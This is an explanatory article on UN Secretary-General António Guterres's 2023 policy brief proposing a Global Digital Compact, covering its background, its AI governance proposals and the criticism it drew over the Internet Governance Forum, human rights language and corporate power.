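# The UN Secretary-General's 2023 Policy Brief on a Global Digital Compact

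## Where the brief came from and what it argued

*A Global Digital Compact* (2023), a 30-page policy brief by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, proposed that the world's governments agree on a Global Digital Compact, a shared set of principles, objectives and actions for the internet, data and artificial intelligence. The Compact was to rest on human rights and serve the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims for 2030 that UN member states endorsed in 2015. The brief was the fifth of eleven that developed ideas from *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres's 2021 report on reforming international cooperation. He issued the series ahead of the UN's Summit of the Future, due in September 2024.

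The brief was not binding. A Secretary-General can propose, convene and appoint advisers, but only member states can adopt a compact. Guterres described the brief as one "input" to the preparations for the summit, and at the end called its ideas "neither exclusive nor exhaustive". When he presented it to member states, he repeated that the decisions were "in the hands of Member States" (United Nations, *The Secretary-General remarks at the launch of three policy briefs*). The document's symbol, A/77/CRP.1/Add.4, marks it as a conference room paper, a working document for delegates that does not have the standing of a resolution.

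### Twenty years of digital cooperation at the UN

Governments met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005 for the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). They agreed on "action lines", themes under which governments and UN agencies would use information technology for development, and on the Tunis Agenda, which set out principles for governing the internet. A UN commission still follows up on the summit every year, and the General Assembly reviews it every ten years, with a review due in 2025. In its submission to the consultation on the Compact, WSIS reported a database of more than 14,000 technology projects.

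The summit also led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting on internet policy that first convened in 2006. Companies, engineers, academics and campaigners take part alongside governments, and the forum adopts no binding decisions. The UN calls this format "multi-stakeholder", as opposed to "multilateral", which means between states. The distinction matters in internet policy because states do not run the internet's core systems. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names, and the Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards. People in the field call such organisations the technical community.

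Guterres set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018 (IISD, 2019). Melinda Gates, the philanthropist, and Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, chaired its 20 members. The panel and its staff engaged with more than 4,000 people over nine months, according to the United Nations' *High-Level-Panel for Digital Cooperation Launches Report & Recommendations*. The panel's June 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, concluded that cooperation had failed to keep pace with technology and sketched three possible structures for improving it. The report also suggested that the UN mark its 75th anniversary in 2020 with a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation", an early form of the Compact that would set out shared goals, principles and priority actions.

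The commitment missed the panel's schedule. Guterres responded to the panel with the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), issued that June. In September 2020 member states adopted an anniversary declaration with a brief pledge on "shaping a shared vision on digital cooperation". A year later, in *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres proposed the Compact by name. EuroDIG's *Global Digital Compact* records the original plan for governments, companies, civil society and others to prepare the text in a joint "technology track", for agreement at a summit in September 2023. The summit later moved to 2024. Komaitis (2024), in *The Global Digital Compact*, notes that the idea came from the Secretary-General's side, whereas UN processes of this kind usually begin with an instruction from member states.

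The brief also drew on the High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, a group of outside advisers to Guterres. The Board published its report in April 2023, the same month he dated the brief. Guterres cited the Board on nearly every large question and invited states to consider its call for a Global Data Compact, a separate agreement on data governance, by 2030. He mentioned the Board's proposal for a global commission on just and sustainable digitalization, but instead proposed an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up on the Global Digital Compact.

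### The consultation in progress

By the time the brief appeared, member states had begun a process of their own. In October 2022 the President of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors, Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Claver Gatete of Rwanda, as co-facilitators, the diplomats who lead member states towards a text. Eneström and Gatete (2023), in *Proposed roadmap for intergovernmental process on the Global Digital Compact*, set out a calendar that ran from informal consultations in January 2023 to negotiations in late 2023 and 2024. They took their agenda from seven issues in *Our Common Agenda*:

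- connecting everyone, including all schools, to the internet
- avoiding fragmentation of the internet
- protecting data
- applying human rights online
- accountability for discrimination and misleading content
- regulating AI
- digital commons, meaning digital resources open to all

They also used the Sustainable Development Goals as a basis. The result was eight thematic sessions, which the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page lists on six days between 27 March and 14 June 2023. The brief's eight areas match these sessions one for one, so Guterres was following an agenda that delegates already had.

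In parallel, the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, Amandeep Gill, ran a written consultation open to anyone until 30 April 2023. UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024), a set of UN slides, reports more than 400 written contributions from over 6,000 entities, and over 5,000 participants in 15 meetings since February 2023. But Komaitis, whom the administrator of Australia's .au domain commissioned to read the submissions, counted 178, including one duplicate. His count is safer for the written round because it matches the entries in the United Nations' *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact*. The larger figure may include supplementary papers and the members of coalitions that signed jointly.

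Submissions came from governments including the United States, China, Iran and Cuba, companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and the LEGO Group, and civil society groups including Amnesty International and the Chaos Computer Club. The largest category in Komaitis's breakdown was joint submissions by mixed groups of stakeholders, followed by academic institutions and think tanks, then civil society. Few submissions came from poorer regions. No African government made a submission in its own name, although some belonged to groups that made one, and no company from Africa or South America took part. Only 25 submissions dealt with all the themes.

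Guterres could not have drawn on most of the late submissions. More than four in five entries on the UN's list of submissions date from April 2023, the last month of the consultation and the month of the brief. In an annex to the brief, he credited written inputs from more than 80 stakeholders, about half the final number, along with contributions from 20 UN entities and meetings in 16 cities between June 2022 and March 2023.

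Sources give different dates for the brief because it has several. The official text is dated 25 April 2023, and the co-facilitators had promised it for that month in their road map. It was not yet public, and on 5 May *Understanding the Global Digital Compact* (2023), an explainer from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry of internet addresses, still referred to it as upcoming. The designed public edition is dated May 2023. Guterres presented the brief to member states in New York on 5 June, the date on the *EU Statement* (2023) by Olof Skoog, the EU ambassador who spoke at the same meeting. Two other briefs, on the international financial system and on alternatives to gross domestic product, were presented the same day.

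### Divides and a governance gap

Guterres began with inequality in internet access. He wrote that the number of people with access had grown from 1 billion in 2002 to 5.3 billion by 2023, but that 2.7 billion were still offline, including more than 1 billion children. In Europe 89 per cent of people were online, compared with 21 per cent of women in low-income countries. A smartphone cost more than 40 per cent of average monthly income in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. A chart in the public edition shows that a 2-gigabyte mobile data package cost 9.3 per cent of income per head in low-income countries and 0.4 per cent in high-income ones. The international affordability target is 2 per cent.

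The second of the brief's three divides, after access, concerned data. A few global companies handle most of the world's data traffic, and Guterres warned that many developing countries might end up supplying raw data and then paying for the services it makes possible. He called the third divide, in innovation, "even more stark". The United States and China had half of the world's largest data centres, 70 per cent of top AI talent and almost 90 per cent of the market value of the biggest digital platforms. He linked these divides to wealth inequality in general, noting that between 1995 and 2021 the richest 1 per cent took 38 per cent of the growth in global wealth, while the poorer half of humanity took 2 per cent. These wealth figures do not isolate the contribution of digital technology. Guterres's claim that it is speeding up the concentration of economic power relies more on the fortunes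 of technology billionaires, which totalled $2.1 trillion in 2022.

Guterres argued that "a massive governance gap" lay behind the divides, and that it was now "harder to bring a soft toy than an AI chatbot to market". The sentence about toys has no footnote and is better read as an illustration than as a finding. Toy makers in most large markets must meet safety standards before selling anything, and in spring 2023 few countries had a comparable test for chatbots. The comparison sets up his later proposal to apply the safe-design standards familiar from cars, food, medicines and toys to digital products.

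The Secretary-General attributed the gap mostly to the limits of government. He argued that because private companies develop the technology, governments are always regulating after the fact. Decades of underinvestment have left public institutions with too few people who can assess new systems, and these institutions cannot match private salaries. Regional, national or industry rules would not be enough on their own, because they might split the internet into incompatible zones and leave poorer countries further behind. He conceded that the UN was "only one actor in this firmament", but said it was the only global body able to bring everyone together.

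He also compared digital technologies to air and water, resources that must be available worldwide for everyone's well-being. The analogy fits some digital technologies, such as internet protocols and open-source software, which communities already maintain in common. It is less apt for the privately owned platforms and AI systems that he had just described as the source of the problem.

### The eight areas of action

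Guterres concluded from this diagnosis that cooperation was urgently needed in three fields: closing the digital divide, making online space safe, and governing AI. He divided these into eight areas, each with objectives and actions. States would lead the Compact. Companies and civil society groups could help carry it out if they endorsed its principles and committed to aligning their own policies with them.

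| Area | One proposed action | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Digital connectivity and capacity-building | Raise the pledge target of the Partner2Connect Digital Coalition, a drive to fund connectivity, to $100 billion by 2030 | International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency |
| Digital cooperation for the Sustainable Development Goals | Make 90 per cent of the data for tracking the Goals public by 2030 | All stakeholders |
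| Upholding human rights | Establish a digital human rights advisory mechanism | Member states |
| An inclusive, open, secure and shared internet | Avoid blanket internet shutdowns | Member states |
| Digital trust and security | Set up bodies such as social media councils to hold platforms to common standards | Social media platforms |
| Data protection and empowerment | Protect personal data and privacy by law | Member states and regional organisations |
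| Agile governance of AI and other emerging technologies | Establish a high-level advisory body for AI | Member states |
| Global digital commons | Share regulatory experience and align national and industry practice with international principles | All stakeholders |

Guterres wanted the Compact to contain "achievable and measurable actions". Most of the measurable ones are in the first two rows. Besides the $100 billion in pledges, he proposed training 1 million "digital champions" for the Goals by 2030, a quarter of them in Africa, and speeding up work to connect every school by the same year. He asked donor governments to set aside a share of development aid for digital transformation, particularly for building the capacity of public administrations, but left them to agree on the percentage. He also proposed that multilateral and regional organisations pool funds to help governments plan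 and design digital public infrastructure, the shared systems on which public services run.

The proposals on the internet itself are more political. States would commit to avoiding blanket shutdowns but could still take targeted measures that were proportionate, non-discriminatory, openly reported and lawful under human rights law. They would also refrain from damaging the infrastructure that keeps the internet running. All parties, including companies, would uphold net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike.

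Guterres proposed addressing harmful content mainly through codes of conduct. Online safety regulators from different countries would develop common practices that respect freedom of expression, and platforms would share their assessments of how their products affect children with regulators and researchers. He went further on data and asked for legislation, naming the African Union's convention on cyber security and personal data protection and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as possible models. People would be able to withdraw their consent to the use of their data, and independent ombudspersons could support the law. He also suggested that states consider a declaration on data rights, including protection against manipulation and discrimination.

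In the area of human rights, the brief proposed one new institution, the digital human rights advisory mechanism. Member states would commit to establishing it, and the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights would run it. Its first task would be to give practical guidance on human rights and technology issues, building on the work of the UN's existing human rights experts. It would also publicise good practice, and bring governments, companies and civil society together when a legislative or regulatory problem needed a coherent response. For example, a government drafting an online safety law might ask it for advice on protecting free expression. Guterres gave it no power to hear complaints, investigate or issue rulings, and he left member states to decide its membership, its budget and who could request its help.

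## What the brief proposed for artificial intelligence

Guterres called cooperation urgent in three fields, one of which was AI. He made the case for action in paragraphs 26 to 30 of the official United Nations text and set out objectives and actions in paragraphs 52 and 53. The heading for the proposals also includes "other emerging technologies", but almost everything under it concerns AI.

### The case for acting

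Guterres argued that legislation and ordinary policymaking were too slow and too compartmentalised to keep up with digital technology, and that AI showed how dangerous the gap had become. Companies were racing to release systems before their outputs were reliable or people could find out why a system had produced a given answer, and nobody had fully assessed the consequences. Cheap, believable fake content was making disinformation worse, and jobs might change faster than institutions could adapt.

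He also worried that governments might adopt AI for surveillance, court proceedings and warfare without safeguards to keep those uses lawful, and that weapons acting without human control could take international security into "uncharted waters". He gave the benefits one paragraph, which mentioned climate mitigation, disaster response and economic efficiency.

Guterres cited no evidence for these warnings, and several of them are forecasts. His complaint about early release was the easiest to check, because chatbots were already in wide use in spring 2023 and their makers were warning users about false answers.

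Guterres counted more than 100 sets of ethical principles for AI, many of which called for systems to be reliable, transparent, accountable, overseen by humans and capable of being shut down. His 2020 *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* gave a figure of more than 160, so neither number should be taken as exact. He was concerned that the frameworks built on these principles, for managing risk and compensating those harmed, did not work together across borders. He wrote that industry self-regulation was "not enough", and that governments, companies and others should make sure new technologies respected human rights and values before they were widely used.

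### The four objectives

Guterres proposed that the Compact aim for the following:

- AI systems that are transparent, reliable, safe and under accountable human control, in both their design and their use
- governance centred on transparency, fairness and accountability, with governments responsible for identifying and addressing risks, and researchers and companies responsible for monitoring their own systems, disclosing the risks and dealing with them
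- a framework for "agile governance" that combines international norms, national regulation and technical standards, and through which countries and industries exchange lessons
- coordination among regulators in fields such as competition, tax, consumer protection, online safety and data protection, so that new technologies stay in line with "our human values"

These objectives are broad enough for most governments to accept. They also rely heavily on the companies to monitor and report on their own systems, and Guterres did not say who would check the reports.

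### What states should do

Guterres addressed every AI action to member states, although most of the actions also need companies to take part. He said states should take five of the actions, but only that they should "consider" another three. Unlike his proposals on connectivity, none of the AI actions has a budget, a numerical target or a date.

Guterres wanted states to "urgently launch", together with industry, a global research and development effort to make AI systems safe, fair, accountable, transparent, interpretable, trustworthy and aligned with human values. An interpretable system is one whose workings people can understand. Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue what people want, which is difficult because a system can follow an instruction literally and still defeat its purpose. Guterres did not say where the effort would be based, who would pay for it,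 or whether companies would have to share their results, so it could have meant anything from a joint laboratory to a loose network of national grants.

The brief also proposed that states and industry associations agree on guidelines for particular sectors, covering how to design, use and audit AI tools. UN agencies could help with checks and impact assessments. Guterres named UNESCO, which has a recommendation on the ethics of AI, and the World Health Organization, which has guidance on AI in health. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, for instance, could use such a guideline to decide what evidence to ask the seller for.

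To address harm after release, states, developers and platforms would also commit to setting up human rights and ethics teams and independent, multidisciplinary oversight boards. They would document and report cases in which AI systems caused harm, share what they learned and develop ways to remedy the harm. Guterres did not say who would receive the reports. In March 2023, shortly before the brief appeared, 41 experts from 25 organisations, including DeepMind and the OECD, pooled their ideas for the Future of Life Institute's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023). They proposed more definite measures, including a database of AI accidents built by the UN. Without a shared database, a regulator in Kenya would have trouble learning from a failure that a developer had recorded in Canada.

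Guterres also asked states to build up their regulators' expertise in different fields, as well as their judges' expertise. States would need it to write rules and to buy AI systems for public services. He took the point about judges from the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism. *A Breakthrough for People and Planet* (2023), the board's report, compared digital disputes with environmental ones, for which courts had already needed specialised knowledge. This is one of the brief's more practical proposals, because a country can act on it without waiting for others.

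The remaining action was to establish an advisory body on AI, which Guterres described in more detail than anything else in the AI section.

None of these five actions deals directly with the early releases that Guterres had complained about. They would not require companies to show that a system was reliable or explainable before releasing it. Participants in the Future of Life Institute consultation had suggested that developers open their most advanced systems to public or independent inspection before deployment. Although Guterres had compared chatbots with soft toys, he proposed nothing similar.

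### What states should only consider

The three optional proposals are the ones most likely to cost a fixed amount of money or to forbid something outright.

Guterres suggested that states consider requiring a minimum percentage of AI investment to go to governance and alignment. He did not specify the percentage or whether the rule would cover private companies, public spending or both. A 1 per cent minimum on private investment, for example, would require a company investing $5 billion a year in AI to spend $50 million on this work, but a minimum that applied only to public research grants would not affect that company.

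Guterres also asked states to consider a fund for research and preparedness on the existential risks that could arise from "ungoverned AI evolution". An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or permanently ruins its prospects, and his AI proposals mention such risks only here. He said the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism had recommended the fund, which overstates what the board wrote. It had recommended a timeline for building a global architecture for AI, based on common standards, and added that this work "could also be linked to a fund". Guterres left the timeline out of his proposals.

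The last of the three was a possible ban on uses of technology that cannot be justified under international human rights law, including those that fail the tests of "necessity, distinction and proportionality". A measure is necessary if it is needed to achieve a legitimate aim, and proportionate if its harm is not excessive in relation to that aim. Scanning every face in a city's streets to catch a few fare dodgers would probably fail both tests. Distinction comes from the law of armed conflict, which requires forces to tell combatants from civilians, so Guterres seems to have had military uses in mind as well. But he did not list any uses to prohibit, or say whether the bans would be national or international.

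The brief contains no separate action on weapons, possibly because Guterres left peace and security to another brief in the series, *A New Agenda for Peace*. He had been less cautious elsewhere. In the 2020 United Nations roadmap, he recalled his earlier call for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The High-Level Advisory Board wanted the Summit of the Future to set a deadline for draft regulations on these weapons and states to consider banning nuclear launch platforms outside human control.

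### The proposed advisory body

Guterres had already announced in the 2020 United Nations roadmap that he intended to set up a "multi-stakeholder advisory body on global artificial intelligence cooperation" to guide him and the international community. He identified three problems: developing countries were largely absent from the main international discussions of AI, existing initiatives had no common platform, and public authorities lacked expertise. The United Nations' one-page summary of the plan, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives its purposes as building capacity around the world, widening representation and using AI for the Sustainable Development Goals.

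He had not created that body by the time of the brief, in which he proposed a very similar one. Its members could again come from governments, UN entities, companies, academic institutions and civil society, though he now wrote "Member State experts" instead of "Member States". The proposed work was now more focused on regulation. The body would meet regularly to consider new governance arrangements in different countries, regions and industries. It could suggest ways to make ethical, safety and other regulatory standards compatible with one another and with human rights and the rule of law. It could also publish its conclusions and, where relevant, make recommendations, including options for "internationally agreed measures and standards".

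In paragraph 65 he also proposed that the body organise an exchange of experience between governments and industry, help researchers and innovators with guidance on developing responsible AI, and support the annual Digital Cooperation Forum.

The body would have had no power to inspect a company, demand information, approve a system or impose a penalty. Governments would still have had to adopt any international standard it suggested. That spring, participants in the Future of Life Institute consultation had proposed to the UN an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific knowledge for governments. The body Guterres proposed would instead have compared rules and standards, with no explicit duty to assess the science. He did not settle its size, its budget or how its members would be chosen.

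In 2020, Guterres had intended to establish the body himself, but in the brief he assigned the task to member states. In the end he launched an AI Advisory Body on his own initiative in 2023, as he recalled a year later in *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*.

According to the official text, states should establish the body "within the framework of the Global Data Compact", not the Global Digital Compact. The designed United Nations edition of May 2023 and the Digital Watch website's transcription of the original PDF have the same wording, so the error, if it is one, was not introduced in the typesetting of one edition. This agreement does not show that the wording was deliberate, since all three copies reproduce the same text.

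The reference to a "Global Data Compact" is most likely a slip for "Global Digital Compact". The Global Data Compact was the non-binding data agreement that the High-Level Advisory Board wanted by 2030. The Board described it without mentioning an AI body and made its AI recommendations in a different chapter. Taken literally, Guterres's proposal would have made the AI body depend on a second compact that might be seven years away or never exist. The corrected reading fits much better with paragraph 65, which links the body to the follow-up of the Global Digital Compact.

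### Human values or human rights law

*Food for thought* (2023), by the human rights group Global Partners Digital, objected to the language of the AI section. It said that numerous recommendations called for AI systems to be "aligned with human values" where Guterres should have cited international human rights law and standards, and called this "a huge missed opportunity".

The choice between "human rights" and "human values" has practical consequences. Human rights law consists largely of treaties that states have ratified. It has tests for judging when a government may restrict a right, and bodies that interpret the treaties. Human values have no agreed definition. Under a standard based on values alone, a government could defend mass surveillance by claiming that its society values order above privacy, and critics would have little basis for challenging it.

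The criticism is partly right. In paragraphs 52 and 53, Guterres used "human values" three times, when discussing the research effort, the minimum share of investment and coordination among regulators. But he also invoked human rights three times in paragraph 53. The advisory body would help make standards compliant with "universal human rights and rule of law frameworks", companies would have human rights teams, and the possible prohibitions would rest on international human rights law. In paragraph 29 he wanted technologies to respect "universal human rights and values", and paragraph 65 has a similar pairing. Staff at IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy organisation, read the same proposals more favourably, writing in the online magazine Bot Populi that Guterres had affirmed a human rights "bottom-line" for AI.

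None of the four objectives mentions human rights in general, although one includes labour rights. Among the AI actions, the only explicit reference to international human rights law is attached to the prohibitions, which states need only consider. The placement of these references is a stronger ground for criticising the brief than the mistaken claim that it simply replaced human rights with human values.

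The research proposal's use of "human values" is defensible, because alignment is a technical problem as well as a legal one, and human rights treaties give an engineer little help in training a model to follow its instructions faithfully. That defence does not extend to the objective on regulators. They apply law, and Global Partners Digital had good reason to want the law named there. Guterres had also used firmer language in 2020, when he wanted the planned advisory body to promote AI that was "human-rights based".

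### Whether an advisory body was enough

IT for Change objected to the form of the AI proposals. Its staff argued in Bot Populi that bringing AI into line with human rights "surely needs more than an 'advisory' mechanism". They saw national governments' lack of regulatory knowledge as only part of the problem, since large companies also operate AI models across borders "with impunity". They argued that guidance and examples of good practice would merely preserve the existing situation without international rules.

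Some of the evidence they quoted, the phrases about practical guidance and good practices, comes from Guterres's description of the digital human rights advisory mechanism, not the AI body. This weakens the argument only slightly, since he also tasked the AI body with providing practical guidance.

Guterres preferred a lighter arrangement because he thought legislation too slow for AI and wanted to avoid structures that were "too rigid and slow-moving" in carrying out the Compact. Even the Digital Cooperation Forum would "not seek to negotiate outcomes". The talks on autonomous weapons support his caution. A UN group of governmental experts had been meeting on the subject since 2016, and in April 2023 the High-Level Advisory Board described those talks as deadlocked. Negotiations on binding rules for AI in general could easily have deadlocked too, whereas an advisory body could start work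 quickly and perhaps help prepare for rules later.

National law can also reach transnational companies to some extent. The EU's data protection regulation, which Guterres recommended as a model, applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU. Governments of large markets can impose conditions on foreign companies because those companies want access to customers there. Small and poor countries have much less of this leverage, even with well-trained regulators, so IT for Change's argument is strongest in their case.

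An advisory body could help such countries understand their options, but it could not make a company comply. This limitation matters more because no part of the AI section provided for binding international rules, although Guterres had rejected self-regulation as inadequate. He came closest to proposing them when he suggested that states consider prohibitions and that the advisory body offer options for international measures. Both suggestions would have left the decision to governments, including some in countries where the companies are based.

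## How the brief was received in 2023

Early readers of the brief mostly supported its aims. The library federation IFLA, in *UN Secretary-General's Policy Brief on the Global Digital Compact* (2023), saw "some welcome steps for libraries" and some points that needed clarifying. Global Partners Digital welcomed the digital human rights advisory mechanism because it could make the UN's existing human rights work better known. Critics objected to the brief's institutional proposals, especially the Digital Cooperation Forum, an annual meeting that Guterres wanted for following up on the Compact. They thought the UN already had such a meeting in the Internet Governance Forum (IGF).

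### What the forum would have done

Guterres described the forum in paragraphs 56 to 68 of the official text. He argued that digital policy discussions had been "fragmented and irregular" and that the bodies involved kept duplicating one another's work. An annex lists about 40 of these bodies, conferences and initiatives.

The Summit of the Future would ask Guterres to convene the forum once a year. At the forum, governments, companies and civil society would review progress on the Compact, compare their experience of regulation and look for gaps. Guterres called this arrangement "tripartite". The precedents he cited included the International Labour Organization, where governments sit with employers and workers, and the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep conflict diamonds out of trade.

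The forum would connect existing bodies, which would keep their current work. Internet governance, for example, would stay with the IGF, ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force. The IGF's Leadership Panel, a group of prominent supporters, could bring its conclusions to the new forum. UN staff would use online contributions to write an annual report on progress towards the Compact's actions. An advisory group whose membership changed every two years would help prepare the agenda, and a trust fund could pay for civil society groups to take part.

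The forum would publish maps of progress and short policy notes but not negotiate texts. Guterres hoped it might also lead to a global network of digital regulators, like the one that competition officials from 14 jurisdictions launched in 2001. He did not specify a venue or an operating budget. When he presented the brief in June, he called the forum "the first global framework to bring all stakeholders together" for joint action on digital technology, according to Macau Business' *UN chief proposes Global Digital Compact to mitigate risks of digital technologies*.

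### Duplication of the Internet Governance Forum

Many of the critics objected to that claim because the IGF had been bringing the same groups together since 2006. Global Partners Digital wrote that the new forum "largely duplicates all the current functions of the IGF". A comparison of the brief with the IGF's 2005 mandate mostly supports this.

| Proposed task of the Digital Cooperation Forum | Nearest task in the IGF's mandate |
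|---|---|
| Review progress on the Compact's principles and commitments | Assess how far internet governance reflects the WSIS principles |
| Promote dialogue among existing bodies and reduce duplication | Help bodies with different policy responsibilities talk to one another |
| Share evidence on digital trends | Exchange information and good practice |
| Pool lessons on governance across borders | Exchange good practice and build capacity in developing countries |
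| Identify solutions to new problems and gaps | Identify emerging issues and, where appropriate, make recommendations |
| Highlight priorities for decisions | Bring emerging issues to the attention of relevant bodies and the public |

Only the first task was really new. The IGF could have taken it on, as Global Partners Digital suggested, although the group said the IGF would need more money. auDA, the administrator of Australia's .au domain, also thought the IGF could do much of the proposed forum's work, and that improving an existing institution was less risky than creating a new one.

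Supporters of a new forum complained that the IGF produced much discussion but little action. auDA, one of the IGF's defenders, accepted part of this criticism. It acknowledged that the IGF's working methods did not aim to bring policies closer together, and that the IGF needed to involve governments, businesses and less developed countries more. It also conceded that existing models of technology governance might not be adequate on their own, since bodies such as ICANN have deliberately narrow responsibilities. But a second forum that did not negotiate might not have produced more action. Its main advantage would have been a list of agreed commitments and an annual report measuring progress against them, both of which the UN could have given to the IGF.

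Guterres's argument about the forum's scope was stronger. He wanted the forum to help fill gaps in international data and AI governance, and Gill, his Tech Envoy, distinguished "digital governance" from the narrower "internet governance". The IGF's leaders replied that the Tunis Agenda already defined internet governance broadly enough, and that their recent programmes had covered AI and data. But that definition concerns the evolution and use of the internet, and many AI questions, such as how a hospital should test a diagnostic system, have little to do with the internet.

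The Internet Governance Project, a research group led by Milton Mueller, accepted that the internet was only part of a wider digital system. After the IGF's October 2023 meeting in Kyoto, it argued that the IGF community was already turning to these wider questions and that starting again with a second forum "would set us back years". It also complained that many of the Kyoto sessions on AI were poorly informed, which suggests that the IGF still lacked expertise in the subject. The group attributed the proposal mainly to "internal empire building" by Gill, but offered no evidence of his motives. Unlike auDA, it did not want a more ambitious IGF, because it thought the meeting worked only as a place for networking, debate and voluntary cooperation.

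The IGF's mandate was due to expire in 2025, and some governments disliked its multi-stakeholder character. The Columbia Institute for Tele-Information's *Function Follows Form* (2023), an announcement for a public discussion that June, warned that a rival closer to an intergovernmental body could make the mandate harder to renew.

### The technical community's seat

The word "tripartite" caused a separate dispute. On 19 June 2023, Gill told the European Dialogue on Internet Governance, a regional meeting, that preparations for the forum would involve governments, the private sector and civil society, in which he included the technical community and academia.

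On 21 August, the heads of three technical organisations replied in *A Top-Down Attempt to Minimize the Role of the Technical Community*. Sally Costerton of ICANN, Paul Wilson of APNIC and John Curran of ARIN, the internet address registry for the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean, argued that the technical community "is not part of civil society and it has never been", and that Gill was retreating from agreements made at WSIS and its ten-year review.

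The 2005 Tunis Agenda gives them less support than they claimed. In paragraph 35, governments set out roles for states, the private sector, civil society, intergovernmental organisations and international organisations. In paragraph 36, they recognised the contribution of the academic and technical communities "within those stakeholder groups". This wording does not make engineers a separate group, nor does it place them all in civil society, because an engineer may work for a ministry, a telephone company or a non-profit registry.

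The 2015 review better supports their case. In its third paragraph, governments listed "the technical and academic communities" separately from themselves, the private sector, civil society and international organisations. Costerton, Wilson and Curran counted several similar references elsewhere in the document. Gill's three groups in 2023 therefore departed from the UN's more recent language, but not from a rule dating back to 2005. The G77, a coalition of developing countries, and China also named the technical community separately in their statements that spring, even though both wanted a larger role for governments.

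The classification could have affected who helped set the agenda. If civil society had a fixed share of the seats on the forum's advisory group, network operators and academics would have had to compete with human rights campaigners for them. But in paragraph 66 Guterres described the group as a mixture of "State, non-State and United Nations" participants, so an engineer could have joined as a non-state member without belonging to civil society. He also left ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force in charge of their existing work, so the immediate threat was to the technical community's standing in the new forum rather than to its control of the internet's core systems.

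ICANN's staff published notes on the brief on 13 June, which they described as neither endorsement nor criticism. Some of the notes corrected details, such as the statement that international frameworks "managed" internet protocols. A more serious objection was that Guterres had given no evidence for his description of digital policy discussions as fragmented and irregular, since his case for a new forum relied heavily on it. The staff added that the UN had not asked ICANN to support the forum and had provided no process for commenting on the brief.

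### Governments and New York

Fiona Alexander, a former official at the US Department of Commerce, wrote in CEPA's online journal in July 2023 that Guterres gives "lip service" to multi-stakeholder cooperation but "puts governments in charge" of the internet. She linked his plan to a Dubai meeting of the ITU about a decade earlier, where Russia, China and several Arab governments tried to give the UN more power over the internet.

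Alexander was right that member states would lead the Compact, but she wrongly attributed 26 objectives to the Digital Cooperation Forum. Guterres had proposed them for the Compact as a whole. She also wrote that the forum would meet in New York, although he had not chosen a place. The forum would have been poorly suited to imposing censorship, because it could not negotiate and its tasks included reviewing commitments that might include a pledge to avoid blanket internet shutdowns. The danger she described was more plausible in the longer term, if governments gave the forum greater powers or used it as a reason to close the IGF.

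The Freedom Online Coalition Advisory Network's *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023), published in August, raised similar concerns. The network's members are outside experts who advise the coalition of 38 democracies but do not speak for its governments. The experts described the UN in New York as highly politicised and centred on states, with delegations of generalists who had little experience of multi-stakeholder work. This objection applied to the Compact negotiations regardless of where the forum might eventually meet.

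The network also wrongly asserted that the brief treated the multi-stakeholder model of internet governance as "nonexistent". Guterres wrote that long-established multi-stakeholder institutions govern the internet, and he made strengthening that system one of the Compact's objectives. The network's narrower complaint, that none of his proposed actions on the internet mentioned the model, was better supported.

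### Timing and access

auDA and the Advisory Network objected that Guterres had published his proposals before anyone had analysed the consultation. EuroDIG, in *Let's promote the European vision for digital governance and cooperation* (2023), dates publication to 24 May, less than four weeks after the deadline for written submissions. The consultation with governments had not finished either. In the calendar that the co-facilitators circulated in February, five of the eight thematic sessions, including those on human rights and AI, fell after the brief's official date of 25 April.

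auDA called the brief "an unexpected development", but the co-facilitators had promised it for April, and the same United Nations (2023) calendar scheduled their own summary for June to August. Guterres was therefore following a published plan. The plan itself was open to criticism, since it let him frame the debate before participants had finished speaking. The Advisory Network went too far in saying that some of his themes did not match those of the consultation, because his eight areas corresponded to the eight sessions.

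Civil society groups had a more practical complaint about the co-facilitators. In a May letter, they said that the sessions had been cut from six hours to three, starting with the one on human rights on 8 May (APC, 2023). According to the Advisory Network, the letter also objected that it was unclear how speakers were chosen and that governments, UN agencies and companies were given preference. The network had a similar complaint about nominations for the AI Advisory Body, which Gill opened on 4 August with a deadline of 31 August, when many possible candidates were on holiday.

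### Corporate power and data

IT for Change thought Guterres had been too gentle with companies. In an analysis in Bot Populi, five of its staff wrote that large technology firms had captured public policy during two decades of multi-stakeholder governance. They saw the IGF as part of the problem because its open discussions did not lead to decisions, and thought the new forum would "magnify all the flaws".

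Critics focused mainly on who controls data and profits from it. Guterres had warned that developing countries might become suppliers of raw data, yet he proposed pooling data across borders without settling how the benefits would be divided. If clinics in several poor countries pooled patient records and a foreign company used them to build a diagnostic product, the clinics could still have to pay the full commercial price for it under his proposals. IT for Change argued that rules on sharing the benefits had to come before the pooling, and that giving individuals more choice over their own data would not solve a problem of collective ownership. Guterres had left much of this to the possible Global Data Compact of 2030.

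IT for Change also found the Secretary-General's remedies for corporate misconduct too weak. The brief relied on voluntary codes for platforms and on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which lack means of enforcement. The group wanted him to address digital trade, intellectual property and finance for countries building their own infrastructure. The brief did not propose changes to trade or intellectual property rules, but the group overstated the omission of finance, because the brief proposed pooled funds and a share of development aid for digital projects.

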